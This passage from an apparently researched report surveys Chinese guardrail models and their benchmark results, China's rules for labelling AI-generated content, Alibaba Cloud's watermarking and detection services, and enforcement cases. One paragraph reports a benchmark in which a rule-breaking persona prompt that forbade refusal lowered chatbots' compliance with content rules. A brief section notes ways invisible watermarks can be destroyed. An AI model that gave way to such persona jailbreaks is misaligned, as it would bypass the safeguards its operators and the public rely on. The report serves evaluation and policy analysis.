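| Reasoning | 84.3 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
| Final answers | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |

The models rank in the same order on the Chinese part of the test, except that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores slightly higher than PolyGuard on final answers. TRACE is not fully independent of XGuard's training, because TRACE's unsafe prompts come from S-Eval. But XGuard trails on prompts, where that overlap should help it most, and leads on reasoning and answers, which other models wrote specifically for the test. This is the best evidence that XGuard is a strong guardrail for model output.

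Wu and colleagues also tested whether each guardrail could quote the words that justified its verdict. XGuard-8B did best, but its quotations scored only between 11.7 and 14.9 out of 100 for overlap with the reference evidence. XGuard normally generates an explanation instead of quoting the text, so exact quotation may be an unfair test. But moderators can't rely on XGuard to identify which sentence caused a problem.

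### Political content and the missing link to the product

None of XGuard's 28 categories is named for political sensitivity. The closest are "social disruption", which covers incitement to riots and illegal assemblies, and "extremist ideological trends", which includes radical calls to overthrow established systems. The commercial service has six political labels and five religious ones. XGuard's default categories would therefore not cover everything a Chinese provider has to filter. An operator could add political rules in writing, but the paper includes no test of such rules.

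It is not established whether XGuard runs in AI Guardrails. Alibaba Cloud describes its second engine as a moderation model fine-tuned from Qwen. That description fits XGuard, but it also fits many other models, and Alibaba Cloud was already advertising the engine four months before the XGuard paper appeared. Customers of AI Guardrails can define their own labels and instructions, much as XGuard's operators can, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't identify the model that applies them. The XGuard paper doesn't mention AI Guardrails.

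### Tests against Chinese rules

In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on the kinds of content that Chinese rules prohibit. The team, led from Tsinghua University, built its own guardrail, also called CHILLGuard, and a test set of 51,745 Chinese samples. The test set's 31 categories fall into the same five groups as those in the national standard. Many of the prompts use homophones, cultural allusions or irony to hide their meaning. Alibaba Cloud says its two engines can detect this kind of disguise.

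CHILLGuard's largest model scores 89.8 on this set. The best of the others, Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode, scores 77.4. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 76.3 in strict mode but only 43.8 in loose mode. An operator who chose loose mode for its good results on English responses would miss much of what China's rules prohibit.

CHILLGuard had an advantage because its makers used the same process to build its training data and the test. Their scores for Qwen3Guard also look low in places. On Chinese answers from the PolyGuard dataset, Yu and colleagues give the 4-billion-parameter model 62.6 in strict mode, whereas the Qwen team reports 76.1 and AAIG 77.6. Differences in how the teams prepared the text may explain the gap. The study doesn't cover XGuard or the complete AI Guardrails service, whose second engine might catch some of what Qwen3Guard misses.

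Chat models often follow Chinese content rules without an external filter. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions, including 203 about China's constitution. Alibaba's Qwen3 complied 98.0 percent of the time, close to Claude 4.5's 98.3 percent. One of the three models that judged the responses by majority vote was Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-plus, but the panel agreed with legal experts on 98.8 percent of a sample of 249.

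When Cui and colleagues told the models to adopt a rule-breaking persona and forbade them to refuse, average compliance fell from 97.0 to 90.6 percent for Chinese models and from 88.6 to 61.4 percent for the others. A filter in front of the model is most useful against prompts like these, but the researchers did not test any.

### A guardrail inside the model

AAIG's newest guardrail, *PGuard* (2026), appeared in November. It leaves the chatbot unchanged and uses the internal calculations the chatbot already performs as it reads a prompt and writes an answer. Qwen3Guard and XGuard, by contrast, are separate models that have to read a text themselves. At each token, PGuard takes a weighted average of signals from several of the chatbot's layers, with weights that vary by token. A small classifier turns the result into a probability for each type of risk, again with adjustable thresholds.

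PGuard has three versions. The simple one judges each token's signals separately, while the other two keep a running summary of signals from earlier tokens, which improves detection when a risk builds up over several sentences. PGuard has 29 categories, adapted from XGuard's 28, and also covers images, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

PGuard's main benefit is speed. In AAIG's own tests, it adds 0.82 to 2.26 percent to the total running time of a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the lab measured an average F1 of 83.6 on text prompts, which it describes as approaching the level of separate guardrails. On prompts with images, it measured 74.1 for PGuard and 47.4 for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

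An operator can also let PGuard screen everything and send only flagged text to a separate guardrail for a closer look. But PGuard needs access to the chatbot's internal signals, so a company that uses a closed model through an API cannot add it and would still need an external filter like AI Guardrails.

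## Visible labels, hidden marks and the detection of AI-made content

In China, an AI-generated image that passes every content check still needs a label. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as the Labeling Measures, took effect on 1 September 2025, as did GB 45438-2025, the national standard that gives the technical details. Unlike the standard for testing models, GB 45438-2025 is mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes an English translation, describes mandatory national standards as having almost the force of law.

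### What a generator must add

The rules distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels. Implicit labels are stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data kept with the content, where users don't readily notice them.

Explicit labels are compulsory when a service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping and image generation. Implicit labels are compulsory even when confusion is unlikely, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the Oxford China Policy Lab's review of the first ten months under the rules.

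| Content | Form of explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small "AI" mark, at the start, at the end or in the middle |
| Images | Words at an edge or corner, at least 5 percent as tall as the shortest side |
| Video | Words of the same relative size at an edge or corner of the opening picture, for at least two seconds |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |

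In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel video, the label's text must be at least 54 pixels tall. A chatbot can keep a notice on screen near the conversation, but anything users download, copy or export must carry its own explicit label.

Users can ask for output without the explicit label, but the implicit label stays in the file. The provider may agree if its user agreement states the user's duty to label the content, and it must keep a log of what it supplied for at least six months. Providers must also submit material about their labelling when they file an algorithm or go through a safety assessment.

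The implicit label has seven fields. The example values below come from Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, which masks parts of the codes. The two security codes are shortened here.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `Label` | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if a platform suspects it | `1` |
| `ContentProducer` | Name or code of the generating service | `0011913301****` |
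| `ProduceID` | That service's number for the content | `LGg1FYm0Tj-s4Ek****` |
| `ReservedCode1` | Optional security data from the generating service | `LBkc9peJ0G...` |
| `ContentPropagator` | Name or code of the platform spreading the content | `001191330106MA2C****` |
| `PropagateID` | That platform's number for the content | `LGg1FYm0Tj-s4Ek_****` |
| `ReservedCode2` | Optional security data from the platform | `LBkc9peJ0G...` |

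The producer's code starts with the version of the coding rules (00), the type of entity (1 for an organisation) and the type of identifier (1 for a company's official credit code). The credit code follows, then digits for the service or model. When a generator first writes the label, it also puts its own details in the platform's fields, so the two sets match in the example.

The reserved fields can hold a digital signature, and the Chinese text of the standard gives an example of one, but signing is optional. Without a signature, a platform has little way to tell a genuine label from a copied or edited one. In Alibaba Cloud's explanation of the format, the sample value for these fields is the MD5 hash (a short digital fingerprint) of an empty input, a placeholder that would provide no protection. The tables there also misspell several field names, for example `ReserveCode1` for `ReservedCode1`,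 so the standard is the safer source for developers to copy from.

### What a platform must check

Social networks, video apps and other services that spread content must first check for an implicit label, and the notice they show depends on what they find.

| Evidence | Notice to viewers | `Label` value |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label says AI made the content | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
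| No implicit label, but the user declares that AI was involved | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

A user's own admission therefore carries less weight than a metadata field the user could have edited. In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. The standard allows only one implicit label per file, so a platform presumably updates an existing label instead of adding a second.

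Users must declare AI-made content when they publish it. The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. Neither the Measures nor the standard sets a minimum accuracy for the third row of the table, where the platform has to judge the content itself.

### How Alibaba marks generated content

Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes three steps: detecting AI-made content, adding digital watermarks and verifying that the result complies. Alibaba Cloud says it refined these steps in Qwen and other Alibaba products, and that TC260 recognised the solution as a practice case, an example of how to apply GB 45438-2025. This is official approval, but Alibaba Cloud publishes no test results with it. The guide covers detection in detail but gives little detail on how verification works.

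Alibaba marks an app's newly generated images during the output check. The app sends each image to `img_response_security_check`, one of the services behind the MultiModalGuard call. If watermarking is on, the response includes a download address for a marked copy, the address's expiry time, and the copy's size and MD5 hash. The app has to download the copy before the address expires and show it in place of the original. It can use the hash to confirm that the download is intact.

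A marked copy may still be unsafe to publish. In Alibaba Cloud's sample response, the watermarking succeeds, but another check finds a superlative that China's advertising law prohibits, and the overall suggestion is "block". The guide also doesn't state whether the marked copy contains the seven metadata fields. The Measures require metadata but only encourage watermarks in the content itself, so a customer should inspect a marked file before relying on it.

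Alibaba Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about which content AI Guardrails can watermark. The product overview lists invisible marks for images and text, but the newer introduction to AI Guardrails lists them only for images. The API matches the newer page. It returns a marked file, the only example is an image, and it has no field for a marked version of a chatbot's answer. It is safer for a provider to assume that AI Guardrails doesn't watermark text.

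Alibaba Cloud sells a separate watermarking call, `CreateWmEmbedTask`, through its Secure Access Service Edge (SASE) platform, a product for corporate network security. It accepts documents, images, audio and video. For a video, it can add visible words, an invisible number and the metadata label in one job. The number has 32, 40 or 64 bits, which is enough to store an identifier that can be looked up in a database, but not the full label. For images, customers can choose from five embedding strengths. A stronger mark survives more editing but lowers image quality.

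The worked example in the Alibaba Cloud guide, which puts "AI Generated" in red in the bottom right corner of a video, may not produce a compliant file. The font size is 32, and if the unit is pixels, the words are too small for any video whose shortest side exceeds 640 pixels. According to the guide, the metadata must also begin with `AIGC=` or the service can't add it, but the encoded metadata in the example begins with `AIGC%3D`, where `%3D` is a URL-encoded equals sign. Unless the service converts it back, a developer who copies the example could get the visible words without the metadata. The guide's only test of success is seeing the words on the video, which wouldn't reveal that the metadata is missing.

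The newest product is Alibaba Cloud's *AI DeepSign*, from 2026. Alibaba Cloud presents it as a platform that companies can use to establish where AI content came from, control its risks and make it traceable. The company describes the digital identities the platform attaches as "tamper-proof" but doesn't explain the technology behind them, so there is no basis yet for accepting that description.

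### Reading a label and guessing an origin

When someone uploads an image, the platform can send it to `aigcDetectorFull`. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation Enhanced Edition 2.0* describes two possible findings. `aigc_byMeta` means the file contains an implicit label, and `aigc_byFeature` means the image looks AI-made. These correspond to the first and third rows of the platform table. The service has no access to what the user declared, so the platform has to collect that itself.

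The two findings can be wrong in different ways. Reading a label is a lookup, and the sample response returns the label's fields with a confidence of 100. That confidence applies only to the presence of the label. A real photograph with a forged label would get the same result, and an AI image whose label had been removed would not trigger the finding. `aigc_byFeature` is a statistical judgment based on the picture, so it can work without a label, but it can also wrongly flag a human artist's work as AI-generated.

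The sample response rates the labelled image as "high" risk, so a platform that applied its usual blocking rule would remove the image for being properly labelled. The appropriate action is to add a notice.

Alibaba Cloud has similar detectors for other kinds of content, but most of them only infer an origin.

| Content | Service | Infers AI origin | Reads implicit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | `aigcDetectorFull` | Yes | Yes |
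| Images, including partial AI edits | `aigcDetector_ultra` | Yes | Not listed |
| Video | `videoAigcDetector` | Yes | Yes |
| Audio | `voice_aigc_detector` | Yes | Not listed |
| Text | `text_aigc_detector` | Yes | Not listed |

A platform for podcasts or music would therefore need another tool for the first check the Measures require. Text pasted into a post has no file metadata, so the platform must rely on visible labels, the user's honesty or the detector.

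The Alibaba Cloud best-practice guide says its image workflow can catch photos that AI has only partly changed, but the workflow calls `aigcDetectorFull`, which has no result label for them. A platform that wants to read labels and also find partial edits needs two calls, at 30 and 200 yuan per 10,000 images. The social app Xiaohongshu, or Rednote, receives over nine million posts a day, according to OCPL. If each post had one image, the 30-yuan call would cost about 27,000 yuan a day at Alibaba Cloud's list prices, and both calls about 207,000.

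### What survives, and how often detectors fail

Alibaba Cloud publishes no figures for how accurate these detectors are or how well its watermarks survive editing. Evidence about other companies' tools gives some idea of what to expect. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on fully AI-made images but 55 percent on real images that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one image generator can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer generators, and compression reduces accuracy further.

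Even a fairly good detector can wrongly flag many images when most uploads are human-made. Suppose it catches 90 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 uploads are AI-made, it correctly flags 90 images and wrongly flags 45, so one flag in three is a mistake.

Taking a screenshot removes metadata, and converting the file, exporting it from editing software or uploading it to another platform can too. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound.

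*UniMark* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory that adds and tests such marks. Like Alibaba's SASE call, the toolkit works on finished files, so it doesn't need access to the model that made them. To test a mark, it embeds a message, damages the file, then extracts the message and compares it with the original. The image tests use 25 kinds of damage, including blurring and JPEG compression. The video tests drop or average frames, and the audio tests add noise, stretch the sound or compress it to MP3.

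One of the toolkit's measures is bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits recovered correctly. Guessing gives about 50 percent, so a score near that level means the mark is gone. Even a high score may not be enough to trace a file. If 31 of 32 bits survive, bit accuracy is almost 97 percent, but unless the system can correct the error, the recovered number is wrong and could match another record.

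Li and colleagues describe the image and video marks in UniMark as robust to cropping, resizing and dropped frames, but their paper contains no scores and no tests of Alibaba's watermarks. In general, marks of this type can survive ordinary handling but are weaker against deliberate removal. OCPL reports that redrawing an image with AI, making small adversarial changes or compressing it heavily can destroy an invisible mark while leaving the image looking much the same.

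### Uneven practice and enforcement

An AI-written digest published with Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) says that, as companies began to comply, Zhipu's chatbot added a disclaimer to copied text, and Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, asked creators to declare AI use and planned to detect undeclared use.

Platforms still labeled AI content unevenly in mid-2026. OCPL found that ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina gave unmarked output to paying users, which turned the exception for user requests into a paid feature. It also reported that many clearly AI-made videos on Rednote and WeChat still had no labels in early June, and that some digital artists were livestreaming their work to prove they had made it themselves. These are one researcher's observations, not a measured error rate, but they show platforms failing both to label AI content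 and to recognize human work.

The CAC has punished failures to label. It was already targeting missing explicit and implicit labels in late 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* update. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026) records a group of cases against online platforms in February 2026. On 28 April, Reuters reported that the CAC had summoned, warned and penalised those responsible for three ByteDance services, Maoxiang, Jimeng AI and the video editor Jianying, without giving details of the penalties. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) adds that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures as well as the labelling rules.

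Smaller companies can lose their product. In a case published on 15 September 2026, regulators ordered a Sichuan company's mini-program (a small app inside WeChat) offline. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) explains that the mini-program had no explicit or implicit labels and didn't ensure that exported content carried visible ones. The company had also skipped its safety assessment, so labelling was not the only reason for the order.

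Alibaba's services appear cooperative in the published record. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports on the second phase of the CAC's campaign, in which officials removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC named Qwen among the chatbots that had tightened their labelling, and Taobao among the platforms that had improved detection. In Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, the regulator advised major platforms individually on compliance. The CAC's Chinese notice doesn't name those platforms, and it partly masks the names of the apps it criticises. None of the ByteDance or Sichuan cases involved Alibaba.

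The CAC has praised Taobao, but OCPL found sellers on the platform offering paid services that remove visible watermarks from AI-made images and videos.
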